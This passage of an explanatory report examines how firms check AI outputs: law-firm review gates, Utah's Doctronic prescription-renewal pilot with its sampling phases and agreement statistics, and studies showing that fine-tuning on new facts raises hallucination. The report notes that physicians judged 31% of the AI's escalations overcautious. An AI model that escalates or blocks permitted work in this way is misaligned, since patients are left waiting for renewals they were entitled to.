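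A firm will probably gain more by giving the checker different information than by adding more models. If one model drafts the shopkeeper's letter from memory and another checks it from memory, both may misremember the same rule. A checker that receives the decision can compare the letter with it, although Verma's results show that it will still miss many mismatches.

### Restricting what the system can do

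A gate does not need to catch errors that the system cannot make. Two English law firms authorised by the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, use this approach. One of them, Garfield.Law, helps businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims process. According to the SRA, the firm's system cannot propose case law, because language models are particularly likely to hallucinate it.

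If the restriction works, the firm's letters will contain no AI-invented precedents, however tired the reviewer is. They may still state the wrong amount or date, or omit a defence the debtor is likely to raise. The SRA also expects supervision and monitoring, the client must approve each step, and named solicitors remain accountable for everything the system produces.

In *Future of law* (Thomas, 2026), Garfield.Law's co-founder Philip Young describes the system as a hybrid in which a deterministic program, which always gives the same result for the same input, has overall control of the language model. LawFairy, which the SRA authorised in February 2026, handles immigration matters such as visa eligibility and citizenship. It applies coded rules where the law sets objective criteria. Where a case depends on someone's credibility, or on whether a decision interferes too much with family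 life, it organises the evidence and refers the question to a person.

*Closing the Loop* (2026) proposes a similar design for legal AI. A language model may suggest anything, but a deterministic checker blocks whatever fails verification. Someone first has to translate the law into rules that a program can apply, which is difficult because much of the law leaves room for discretion.

Sönke Lund, a lawyer who chairs an International Bar Association working group on AI, warns that a coded system may fail to recognise an exception its rules don't cover. LawFairy can refer a difficult case to a person only if something identifies it as difficult. A mistake in a coded rule could also affect every client to whom the rule applies, whereas a solicitor's mistake usually affects one. But a firm can test a coded rule on thousands of cases before using it and correct it once for everyone.

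Restricting scope also reduces what the client gets. A system that cannot propose case law is suitable for a routine unpaid invoice but not for the shopkeeper's dispute if the meaning of her break clause depends on precedent. A solicitor would have to research and write that part of the letter.

### What editing costs: the Dartmouth study

Most of these measures take expert time, which is what the firm hoped to save. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* reports that doctors may spend longer editing AI replies than they would writing their own. The study it describes, of 146,000 conversations between patients and clinicians at an American health system, is useful evidence about editing, but it did not measure how long the doctors took.

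In *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) used 144,000 of the conversations for training and drew their test messages from the rest. A language model compared each AI draft with a clinician's reply and counted the sentences the clinician would have to delete and those she would have to add. The researchers combined these counts into a score and treated it as the expected reduction in editing.

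The best systems would reduce edits by 25–26% on this measure. But another clinician's reply, used as a draft, would reduce them by only 24%, so much of the apparent editing reflects differences between doctors rather than errors in the drafts. A doctor might also accept a sound reply that she would have worded differently, so the study could overstate how much she would change.

It did find one important type of omission, the failure to ask about symptoms. Clinicians asked about them in 36% of their replies, while models without special instructions or training did so in 2%. In Dartmouth's example, an AI draft told a 32-year-old woman with constant nausea that she might need to adjust her diet because of her acid reflux drug. The doctor replaced this with a question about whether she could be pregnant.

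Tim Burdick, a family doctor and co-author, says colleagues report that AI drafts save about 25% of their time on shorter messages. He guesses that a draft would bring a substantial benefit only if doctors had to edit less than 30% of it. Both figures are informal, and Dartmouth says future work will measure actual editing time.

Editing is also only part of the time a review gate takes. The doctor has to compare even a correct draft with the patient's record before she knows that it is correct. A clinic could reduce both editing and reading time by approving drafts without checking them, which would make the gate look efficient.

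### Can checking take all the time that AI saves?

In *The Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), Joshua Yuvaraj, a legal scholar at the University of Auckland, argues that when AI makes legal work faster, lawyers have a correspondingly greater need to verify the output by hand. His reasons are that a model has no reliable connection to the facts and does not show how it reached an answer, while a lawyer must stand by everything she submits. He concludes that the net value of AI to lawyers is often negligible. In a passage quoted in LLRX's *Like Lawyers In Pompeii*, he calls that value "grossly overestimated" because people underestimate the cost of verification.

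Yuvaraj (2025), in *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI*, calls this a hypothesis and applies it to research, drafting and document review. Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025) objects that no time-and-motion study supports the argument. It adds that lawyers already verify junior colleagues' memos and that editing a decent first draft is faster than starting from a blank page, but it gives no timings of its own.

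A reader commenting on the article replies that AI creates work that ordinary research would not. A lawyer who finds cases in a textbook or a database starts with real ones, but ruling out a case invented by AI can take a long time. The check is quick with a complete database, but if the database has gaps, the lawyer may not know whether the case is fake or merely missing.

The disagreement is about how much of the checking the professional would have done anyway. Suppose the solicitor would need 60 minutes to produce the shopkeeper's letter herself, with 35 spent reading the lease and looking up the law and 25 spent writing. With an AI draft, she still needs the 35 minutes and perhaps ten more to edit, so she saves 15. If she then spends 15 minutes tracing and removing unsupported statements, she saves nothing. If she skips the reading and legal research, the letter takes ten minutes, but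 35 of the 50 minutes she appears to save come from leaving out that work.

On these figures, AI saves time when writing is a large part of the job and the professional already knows the material. A doctor replying to a simple question from a patient she saw yesterday can judge a short draft quickly. A lawyer can also save time by having AI restructure her own memo, since she will recognise most changes of meaning. She should still compare any shortened passage with the original. Law Journal Newsletters (2026) describes verification as light for low-stakes tasks and heavy for core legal work.

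However, a high-stakes detail can be easy to check. A notice date in a lease can be worth a year's rent, yet a solicitor can confirm it in a minute if the software shows her the right clause. Worledge and colleagues built a default-judgment assistant that helped reviewers in a similar way.

Checking is least likely to save time when the reviewer doesn't know the subject or has to rule out an omission. A model can summarise a medical file in a minute, but the doctor may then have to read the whole file to make sure nothing was left out.

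## When can checking every output give way to sampling?

A firm that checks every AI draft may lose much of the time the drafts save, so it will eventually want to move to checking only some of them. Utah has a written plan for making this change in stages for prescription renewals, where a missed error can injure a patient.

### Utah's agreement with Doctronic

Doctronic, an American company, runs an AI chatbot that renews prescriptions. A patient proves her identity, photographs her pill bottle and answers questions about side effects, allergies and other medicines. The system also checks Surescripts, a national record of filled prescriptions. It then recommends a renewal of 30, 60 or 90 days, or passes the case to a physician. It cannot start a new drug, change a dose or renew controlled substances.

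Normally only a licensed professional may authorise a prescription renewal, so Utah agreed not to enforce some of its licensing rules. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite its title, sets out the terms. In phase one, physicians review every renewal decision for the first 250 patients before it reaches the pharmacy. In phase two, they review every decision for the next 1,000 patients after it reaches the pharmacy. In phase three, they review 5–10% of renewals each month.

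Some press reports describe the review terms differently. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, relying on a Politico report, says that physicians review the first 250 prescriptions in each medication class. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that 10% sampling starts in phase two.

The signed contract supports neither version. Michelle Mello's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) also gives the figure as the first 250 patients. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (April 2026) described sampling as part of phase three only. The director of the state's AI office can amend the plan in writing, but there is no sign that he has changed these numbers, so the signed terms probably still apply. The contract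 ran for 12 months and allowed one extension of up to a year, but it is unclear whether the state granted it.

The pilot was still in phase one at the latest report. ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reported in July that doctors were reviewing every renewal and that the company expected to move to full automation soon. In October, Origo's Hungarian news report *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026) still described a physician approving each one. Before phase one can end, the state requires "consistent safety" as well as 250 patients.

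### Five months of results

In May 2026, Utah published results from the pilot's first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first physician reviewer agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, and a second physician reviewed the case. At least one physician considered the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases.

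The AI escalated the remaining 28% of requests to a physician. Physicians judged 69% of these escalations appropriate and 31% overcautious. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* quotes the state welcoming overcaution in a new system.

At these percentages, the AI recommended about 720 renewals for every 1,000 requests. The first physician approved 655 of them, the second approved another 43 or so, and neither approved the remaining 22. Of the 280 escalated requests, physicians thought 87 did not need escalating.

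Neither report of the results gives the actual number of cases, though Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. The state should know the number, since the contract requires Doctronic to report accepted and denied requests monthly. The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and the state has since begun an independent review.

### Why agreement is not accuracy

A physician and an AI system can agree and both be wrong. Doctronic's physician reviewers judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered, so if the AI failed to ask about something important, the reviewer might not know about it either.

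The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) lists information that a full medical record may contain and a pharmacy record lacks, including recent kidney tests, blood pressure readings and a new pregnancy. The full record may also show that another doctor has stopped the drug, while the old prescription still looks valid. A reviewer without that record could read the whole chat and still approve the renewal.

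Reviewers also agree with the AI more often when they become less careful. Suppose the AI recommends 1,000 renewals, 30 of them unsafe, and physicians never object to a safe one. If they catch 20 of the unsafe renewals, they agree with the AI 98% of the time. If they catch only five, they agree 99.5% of the time, which makes the system look better.

The 97% figure is also weak because the second physician reviewed only cases in which the first had withheld approval, so the second opinion could only raise the agreement rate. If a renewal had needed approval from both physicians, the rate could not have exceeded 91%.

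Disagreement does not prove that the AI was wrong either. Requesting a blood test is different from finding the drug unsafe, and in most of these cases the second physician thought the extra information unnecessary. About three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* rated the risk in the disputed cases from none to "minor-to-moderate" and said that neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. That is mildly reassuring, but Doctronic supplied the analyses, and a patient who becomes ill may not connect the illness with a renewal.

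The Doctronic contract uses agreement with physicians as a benchmark but sets no minimum. Two other Utah pilots do set one: Legion, which renews psychiatric medicines, and Nolla Health, which prescribes acne creams and gels. The Utah Department of Commerce summarises Legion's terms. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) and HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) report Nolla Health's.

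| Pilot | All reviewed before issue | All reviewed after issue | Then | Minimum agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | First 250 patients | Next 1,000 patients | 5–10% a month | None stated |
| Legion | First 250 requests | Next 1,000 requests | Random monthly sample | Over 98%, then over 99% |
| Nolla | First 100 patients | Next 400 patients | At least 10% a month | 95%, with no missed "hard stops" |

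A hard stop is a condition that should always send the patient to a physician. Doctronic's 91% agreement rate would fail the tests in both other pilots, while its 97% rate would pass Nolla's test but fail Legion's. How a regulator counts agreement can therefore decide whether a system advances.

A minimum agreement rate also gives a company a reason to prefer lenient reviewers. Nolla's terms offer some protection against this, because two physicians review each early prescription and a physician chosen by the state's medical board oversees the reviews.

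### The medical board's call for suspension

On 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the immediate suspension of the Doctronic pilot, in a letter signed by 11 of the board's 14 members. The members had learned of the pilot only after it started. They argued that every prescription renewal requires a clinical decision about the dose, side effects and interactions, and that without one a patient might stay on an outdated treatment for months or years.

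The state refused the next day. Its main reason was that a physician still reviewed every renewal, so the pilot already met the standard of care. Officials added that they scored each disagreement for risk, received monthly reports and could modify or cancel the pilot.

The state's reply is reasonable for phase one if the physicians catch most unsafe renewals, but the state has published no measurement of how many they catch. The reply is a weaker defence of the later phases, when the drug may reach the patient before anyone reviews the decision. The American College of Physicians objected to renewing prescriptions without a physician's review at the time of renewal, partly because a renewal request can be a chance to notice that a patient is getting worse. Public Citizen (2026), an American consumer group, warned that human review would become "episodic rather than continuous".

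In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed tighter terms for Doctronic's pilot. Doctronic would stop renewing flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug. It would ask about signs of bleeding before renewing certain blood thinners, and patients taking them would have to see a physician after about 90 days. Doctronic would also delete a clause stating that it could not be held liable for malpractice. HealthDay reports that the state kept the pilot but removed two drugs from it.

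The Office decided not to require access to the patient's medical record. It pointed out that ordinary renewals often get little scrutiny, since doctors covering for colleagues approve requests from a queue and pharmacists in most states can issue an emergency refill from dispensing history alone. The comparison is fair because patients who cannot use Doctronic may get a hurried renewal elsewhere or none at all. But the Office also acknowledged that up-to-date records matter most for long-term illnesses, which are the ones Doctronic's renewals treat.

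### What 250 cases without an error would prove

Suppose that physicians review 250 renewals and find no errors. The true error rate may still be above zero, because a system that rarely fails will often get through 250 cases without failing. If the true error rate is *p* and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* cases is

**(1 − p)ⁿ**

The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%. Taking natural logarithms of (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0, approximately. For small values of *p*, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

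**p ≈ 3 ÷ n**

When a sample contains no errors, the upper bound on the true error rate is roughly three divided by the number of cases, which statisticians call the rule of three. The bound is 1.2% for 250 cases and 0.3% for 1,000. If the true rate were higher than the bound, a sample with no errors would occur less than 5% of the time.

The calculation assumes that reviewers catch every error. If they catch only a share *d* of errors, they see errors at a rate of p × d, and the bound becomes 3 ÷ (n × d). With a detection rate of 60%, the 250 clean cases count as only 150 cases, and the bound rises to 2%.

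| Cases with no error found | Reviewers catch all errors | They catch 60% | They catch a third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% | 2.0% | 3.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.9% |

Physicians caught roughly a third of the faulty drafts in Biro and colleagues' experiment with patient messages. If Doctronic's reviewers were no better, they could find no unsafe renewals in phase one even if one in 28 was unsafe.

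Unless the state decides that every disputed renewal was sound, phase one has had errors. One confirmed error in 250 cases would raise the upper bound on the error rate from 1.2% to 1.9%, and two would raise it to 2.5%, even if reviewers caught every error.

These bounds also apply only to the average error rate across all drugs. Doctronic's list has about 190 drugs, so 250 patients might include only ten who take a blood thinner. If reviewers found no errors in those ten cases, the upper bound for that group would still be about 26%. Reviewing 250 prescriptions in each class, as the press reported, would give each class a 1.2% bound if no errors were found. The contract sorts the drugs into at least nine classes, so this would take at least 2,250 reviews.

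Repeat customers also weaken the evidence. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that many patients return almost immediately to renew a second or third drug. If the same kidney test is missing each time, those renewals are not independent cases. Co-founder Adam Oskowitz said the company could "tune the system" to approve more requests. If it did, the earlier results would come from a more cautious version than the one in use.

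Even an error rate of 0.3% would mean 300 faulty renewals in every 100,000. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000, physicians would have to review 30,000 renewals, find no errors and miss none.

### What changes when review comes after release

Sampling can estimate how often a system fails, but it cannot stop a faulty output that has already gone out. If a system issues 1,000 renewals a month, ten of them faulty, and reviewers catch 60% of the faulty ones they see, checking every renewal before release would stop six faulty ones a month on average.

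| Review | Faulty renewals issued | Found afterwards, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Every renewal, before issue | 4 | 0 |
| Every renewal, after issue | 10 | 6 |
| A random 10%, after issue | 10 | 0.6 |

Reviewing every case afterwards can still protect patients if it happens quickly. A physician who spots a mistake the same evening may be able to cancel the prescription before the patient collects it. If the physician only reviews a monthly sample, she might find the mistake after the patient has already taken 30 days' worth of pills.

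The size of the sample matters more than its percentage. Five per cent of 20,000 renewals is 1,000 cases, enough for a useful estimate, but five per cent of 200 is only ten. Suppose that a new fault affects 2% of renewals and a physician reviews 50 at random that month. If she detects the fault in 60% of the affected cases she reviews, she has about a 45% chance of finding at least one. A firm with few outputs should therefore set a minimum number of reviews and add extra ones for high-risk work.

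Sampling has an advantage over a rushed check of everything. A physician who reviews one case in ten can spend much longer on each, order the patient's full record and find errors that the chat did not reveal. She may estimate the error rate better than colleagues who approve every renewal in seconds. Patients outside the sample benefit only if the firm uses her findings to fix the system or to bring back review of every renewal before release.

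### Could the human check add risk?

In 2025, Philip Young of Garfield.Law, the English debt-recovery firm, told the Law Gazette that he was personally checking everything the firm's system produced, and that this would not be viable if the business took off. By April 2026, he had told Thomas that human lawyers rarely had to adjust the system's work, and that the human in the loop might soon be "more a risk factor than a benefit".

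According to Young, a lawyer at Garfield.Law still checked documents written with a language model before the firm issued them. The firm's founder no longer checked everything himself, and Young predicted that lawyers' checks would stop being useful.

His reasoning can be correct in principle. A reviewer can change a right figure to a wrong one, remove a necessary sentence or hold a document past a deadline. The formula for residual error assumed that she introduced no mistakes of her own. If she spoils a share *s* of sound drafts, the formula becomes

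**residual error = error rate × (1 − detection rate) + (1 − error rate) × s**

Suppose that 5% of drafts are faulty and a reviewing lawyer corrects 70% of them. Her review reduces the number of faulty documents unless she introduces errors into more than about 3.7% of the sound drafts, which only a very careless lawyer would do. If instead one draft in 1,000 is faulty and she corrects 40% of those, introducing errors into one sound draft in 2,500 is enough to cancel the benefit. A very accurate system could therefore be safer without her review, if the errors she adds are as serious as those she removes.

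Young's evidence does not show that Garfield.Law has reached this point. The lawyers may make few changes because the drafts are good, or because they are missing errors, as most of the physicians did in Biro and colleagues' experiment. Young gave no error rate in the interview, and his firm would save money by dropping the check.

A better test would keep both the system's draft and the version the lawyer approved. Independent lawyers could compare each version with the client's file, without knowing which was which, and count the serious errors that review removed and those it introduced. Planting errors in drafts would show how many the firm's lawyers catch. Court records could reveal claims that failed because of a wrong amount, date or defendant.

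The results would support Young if review added at least as much harm as it removed, and refute him if lawyers regularly caught serious errors and introduced few of their own. The test would need to be large, because if one document in 1,000 is faulty, 5,000 documents would contain about five faulty ones, too few for a reliable comparison. It would also need to cover unusual cases, because a firm could get excellent results on routine unpaid invoices and still need a lawyer when the debtor disputes the contract.

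### When to relax a gate, and when to restore it

Some gates are not the firm's to relax. Utah had to suspend enforcement of its licensing rules before Doctronic could plan for unreviewed renewals. Nor would sampling the citations in a brief satisfy the Sixth Circuit, however accurate the software became. Where the rules do allow sampling, the evidence so far suggests these conditions:

- The firm has measured its reviewers' detection rate with planted errors, including omissions.
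- It has chosen a maximum error rate in advance for each type of work, and the upper bound is below that maximum after allowing for missed errors.
- Someone outside the company that sells the system has checked a share of the reviews against the full file.
- Reviewers can usually find and reverse a mistake before it causes serious harm.
- Unusual or high-risk cases still go to a person before release, and tests show that the system recognises them.

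Doctronic has not publicly met the first two conditions. The state's independent review may satisfy the third. Phase two, with every renewal reviewed soon after issue, would be a sensible intermediate step for drugs whose harms develop slowly. It offers less protection to someone on a blood thinner who has started bleeding.

A firm should also decide in advance what will bring back full review. One missed hard stop or one serious injury should be enough, and full review should then continue at least until someone has found the cause. Full review should also return after poor results on planted errors, or after a change to the model, the source data or the kind of work, because the earlier evidence may no longer apply.

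For less serious errors, the firm can resume checking every output before release when the number of faulty outputs in a sample reaches a set limit. Suppose that it tolerates a 1% error rate and reviews 200 outputs a month, so it expects about two faulty ones. If the limit is five, chance alone will trigger full checking in about one month in 20. If the true error rate rises to 4%, the sample will reach the limit in about nine months in ten. These figures assume that reviewers catch every error in the sample, and the limit should be lower if they do not.

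The Utah contract lets the state end the pilot at any time and for any reason, but it sets no error count at which physicians must resume reviewing every renewal before it is issued. Resuming full review would also require enough physicians. If a system issues 10,000 renewals a month and each takes three minutes to review, the reviews would take 500 hours a month. A company that has let its reviewers go may have to stop issuing renewals until it can replace them.

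## Why does fine-tuning not remove hallucination?

Each time a reviewer corrects a draft, the firm gains a faulty text and an approved version, and after a year it may have thousands of these pairs. Fine-tuning the model on them can stop mistakes in format and routine tasks before they reach a reviewer. Teaching the model new facts this way is riskier, even if every correction is right and arrives before a client relies on the old answer. Fine-tuning changes parameters that also produce many other answers, and some that used to be right can become wrong.

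### Training on one corrected tax threshold

Suppose an accountancy firm's model states that a business must register for a sales tax when its turnover reaches £80,000, but the government has since raised the threshold to £95,000. (The tax and all its figures are invented.) The firm writes a training example with the question "At what turnover must a business register?" and the answer "£95,000". The training program then repeats four steps:

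1. It runs the question through the model and records the probability of each possible answer. At first, £80,000 might have a probability of 90% and £95,000 only 2%.
2. It calculates the loss, a number that measures how far the model is from producing the training answer.
3. It calculates the gradient, which shows how a small change to each parameter would raise or lower the loss.
4. It changes all the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

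If we treat the answer as a single unit, the loss is

**loss = −ln(probability of the training answer)**

The loss is 3.9 when £95,000 has a probability of 2%, and 0.1 when it has a probability of 90%. A longer answer consists of many word fragments, and the program combines the losses for all of them. In its simplest form, the update is

**new parameters = old parameters − learning rate × gradient**

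The learning rate is a small number that sets the size of each step. The model gives every possible answer a score, and the program converts these scores into probabilities. One step raises the score of £95,000 in proportion to the 98 percentage points between its probability and 100%, and lowers the score of £80,000 in proportion to its probability of 90%.

The loss depends only on the questions in the training set. Suppose the firm left out a question about when a business may cancel its registration. If an update changes the program's answer to that question from right to wrong, the error does not affect the loss, so training gets no signal to correct it.

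### How the update reaches other answers

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, explain the spread by treating the model's store of facts as a single table of numbers, W. The subject of each question has a key, k, which is the list of numbers that represents it inside the model. Each possible answer has its own list, u. The score of an answer is u · Wk, and one training step on a new fact changes the table by

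**ΔW = η (uₙ − ū) kₙᵀ**

Here η is the learning rate, uₙ and kₙ belong to the new fact, and ū is the average of all the answers' lists, weighted by their current probabilities. Multiplying this change by the key of a different subject gives the effect on that subject. If all keys have length one, the result is

**change in an answer's score on another question = its change on the trained question × overlap between the two keys**

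The overlap is 1 for identical keys and 0 for unrelated ones. In the tax example, the score of £95,000 has to rise by about six points before its probability on the registration question reaches roughly 90%. If the key for cancelling a registration has an overlap of 0.7 with the trained key, the score of £95,000 also rises by 4.2 points on the cancellation question. Suppose the right answer to that question, £78,000, started three points ahead. £95,000 overtakes it, and the model produces a wrong answer that was not in any training data. On a question with an overlap of 0.1, the score rises by 0.6 points and the right answer stays ahead.

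Kaplan and colleagues hold the keys fixed, but a real model has many layers and its keys move during training. They use the theory to predict which facts a model is more likely to lose, not how many it will lose.

### What happened to facts outside the training set

Kaplan and colleagues measured the loss with short questions about which country a place is in, capital cities, and the language and country of origin of artworks. They asked the model each question 20 times, with different sample questions and answers before it. They classed a fact as known if the model was right every time and as unknown if it was never right. Then they fine-tuned the model on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts, and set aside other known facts for testing.

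The known facts in Kaplan and colleagues' training set taught the model how to answer without giving it new information. The facts they held out showed whether training had damaged the model's existing knowledge. The researchers count a wrong answer as a hallucination only if the model answered the same question correctly before fine-tuning, which is narrower than the usual meaning.

Most of their results come from the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, an open model. After one or two passes through the training data, the model had learned the format and answered 93% of the held-back questions correctly. As it went on to learn the new facts, accuracy fell by about 15 points to 78%. When the researchers trained the same model on known facts alone, accuracy stayed stable and ended at 96%, so fine-tuning in itself did not cause the drop.

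Two larger models, Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion, ended at 85–86% accuracy, 11–12 points lower than after training on known facts alone. Accuracy fell further on facts that a model had answered correctly only some of the time, from about 63% to 45% in Llama and from 68% to 49% in the larger Qwen. Specialist rules that appear in few public documents may well be in this group, although the experiment did not include any.

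The study reproduces a finding from *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024), which used PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model. The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. As it learned the unknown facts, its accuracy on other questions fell roughly linearly, by about 0.8 points for each additional tenth of the training set made up of newly learned facts.

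When Gekhman and colleagues trained a model only on facts it didn't know, its accuracy on the best-known test facts fell from 96% at an earlier point in training to 56% once it had memorised all the new facts. Training on where places are could also cause errors on unrelated kinds of question, such as who founded a company.

Stopping fine-tuning early avoided nearly all of this harm, but by then the model had learned only a small fraction of the new facts. The accountancy firm might protect the model's other answers this way, but the model might still give £80,000 as the threshold.

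### Real places, Bergadena and random codes

There are at least two other possible causes. Because fine-tuning rewards an answer to every question, the model might learn to answer any question, whether or not it has the knowledge. Or the model might have limited capacity, so that new facts replace old ones. In either case, the damage should not depend much on what the new facts are about.

Kaplan and colleagues tested this with invented places. Some had names blended from real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The team assigned each place to a real country and trained the model until it had learned every pair. Accuracy on real places fell 39 points from its peak after the model learned one million places with blended names, but no more than 4 points after it learned one million with random identifiers.

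They also made two intermediate sets by replacing one or two pieces of each name with random characters. With 10,000 places in each set, the loss followed the similarity between the invented places and real cities inside the model, which the researchers measured before any fine-tuning:

| Invented places | Similarity to real cities | Accuracy lost on real places |
|---|---|---|
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |
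| One piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |

This is good evidence that similar entries interfere with each other, and against limited room as the main cause. The kind of similarity that matters is less clear. "Bergadena" looks like a city name and also shares spelling with real cities, so the test cannot separate the effect of spelling from that of meaning.

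Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, point to wording as an explanation. They invented people, each with a birth year, a death year, a degree subject and a university, and taught a small Qwen model some of these facts. When they then replaced all the training facts of one type, such as degree subjects, with new ones, the model's accuracy on the facts of that type it had already learned fell by more than half. Its accuracy on other types and on real-world questions fell by less.

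They traced the errors to attention, the mechanism that determines how much each word in the input affects the next word the model produces. After learning new facts, the model gave less weight to the person's name and more to the words around it. Errors spread more to questions with similar wording than to questions with similar meaning. This shift in attention could occur alongside the interference that Kaplan and colleagues describe.

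The damage was smaller when the training set still contained some known facts of the affected type, and adding a few known facts near the end of training repaired much of it. On this evidence, a correction set of new tax thresholds would be a poor choice if it included no thresholds that the model already had right.

### Two ways to protect existing facts

Kaplan and colleagues also tested remedies, the simplest of which is to train only part of the model. A language model alternates between attention layers, which carry information from one word to another, and feed-forward layers, which process each word separately and seem to store much of the factual knowledge. Training only the attention layers largely prevented the loss, but the model learned almost none of the new facts.

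The other remedy is self-distillation. The researchers first trained the model for one pass on known facts and froze a copy of it, called the teacher. They then trained the model on known and unknown facts together, with a penalty for drifting from the teacher's probabilities:

**total loss = loss on the training answers + λ × distance from the teacher's probabilities**

Raising the weight λ made the model lose fewer old facts but take much longer to learn new ones. With λ at 1, accuracy on the held-back facts ended about 2 points below its peak instead of 15. The table gives the final results for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. LoRA, a popular method that trains only a small set of added parameters, helped only a little.

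| Method | New facts answered correctly | Held-back known facts answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| LoRA, best setting | 94.8% | 83.4% |
| Feed-forward layers only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| Self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Known facts only | None taught | 95.8% |

The penalty works on the model's answers. Limiting how much the parameters could change protected far less, because a small change in the wrong direction can still alter a related answer. Holding the model close to the teacher on the 76 most probable word fragments at each point in the text was enough, but doing the same for 76 random fragments gave no protection. A new fact can overtake an old one among the likely alternatives, such as other countries or other thresholds.

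The result for attention layers is a little uncertain. The figures above show that training all of them protected the old facts, but Kaplan and colleagues write in an appendix that this was not enough and that they had to train only one component of those layers.

They also tested both remedies on more realistic data, 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a public set of instructions and responses. With ordinary fine-tuning, accuracy ended 7.4 points below the best in any run, compared with 1.7 points for self-distillation and 0.9 for fine-tuning only the attention layers. But the test had just 229 factual questions, and ordinary fine-tuning lowered accuracy by only 2.6 points, or about six questions, from its level before fine-tuning.

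Self-distillation reduces one source of error but does not make the model reliable. In the main experiment, the model still got about 9% of the held-back known facts wrong, and about 7% of the new facts in its own training set. It would also keep any hallucinations from before fine-tuning that the training data did not address.

### Would a large reasoning model lose as much?

Kaplan and colleagues tested models with up to 8 billion parameters that answer directly. The largest model in any of these experiments was a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, which Dang and colleagues used for supplementary checks. Leading commercial models are much larger, and many generate intermediate reasoning before they answer.

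Losses may be smaller in such models. Kaplan and colleagues theorize that a fact is safer when the right answer starts further ahead of other answers and when the model represents each subject with more numbers. Larger models tend to have both advantages. Some of the lost facts may still be in the parameters but harder to reach, and Kaplan and colleagues cite research in which reasoning helped models recover knowledge they had failed to express.

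But a model that reasons can still lose accuracy when it is fine-tuned on new facts. Dang and colleagues included tasks in which the model had to write out its steps, for example to decide whether two people's degrees were in the same field. Teaching new facts through one of these tasks reduced accuracy on all the others, and on simple questions too. These were small models with a short fixed pattern of steps, so the result only suggests that large models may have the same problem.

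A firm's correction set would also differ from the data in these experiments. Half the facts in the main experiment were new, and the smallest set of invented places had 1,000 entries. Training on that set already lowered scores by several points when the names looked real. Fine-tuning on 40 corrected thresholds might do no measurable harm. But a firm's corrections often have to replace an old answer that the model gives with high probability, and none of these experiments isolated that case. The firm may also be unable to apply the remedies, because a vendor that offers fine-tuning as a service may not let customers freeze layers or add a penalty.

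### When a correction does not spread

Suppose the training succeeds and the model now answers "£95,000" to the registration question. A client with a turnover of £88,000 then asks whether she has to register. She does not under the new threshold, but the model may still write that she does, because nobody trained it on that question. Answering it requires retrieving the new figure in a different context and comparing it with her turnover.

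A correction may still fail to spread beyond the training questions, despite the high scores for new facts in these experiments. Kaplan and colleagues tested the model on the same questions it was trained on, so the 94.6% score shows that it could repeat the facts, but not that it could use them in a letter. The "reversal curse", which Berglund and colleagues reported in 2024, is a well-known example of this failure. A model trained on sentences of the form "A is B" can fail to learn that B is A.

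In *Evaluating Hallucinations in Domain-Adapted Large Language Models*, Porwal and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 2, an older open model with 7 billion parameters, on 1,260 questions and answers about a software library. The test questions closely resembled the training questions, yet 18% of the model's answers were wrong or only partly right. They found that the model had limited ability to combine the new facts and reason about them. GPT-4 did most of the grading, and a current model would probably do better.

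Researchers have also tried knowledge editing, which alters selected parameters to change one fact without a full round of training. This is more targeted but can still disturb neighbouring facts. Kaplan and colleagues cite work by Nishi and colleagues in which an edit reorganised the model's representations around the edited subject and displaced nearby ones.

A correction can also spread too far, so that the model gives the new threshold even when a client asks about a tax year before the change, for which £80,000 is still right. The firm would need training examples for the direct question, several rewordings, businesses on either side of the threshold and earlier tax years. These would help, but no finite set of examples covers every letter in which the threshold might matter.

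### Facts that appear only once in training

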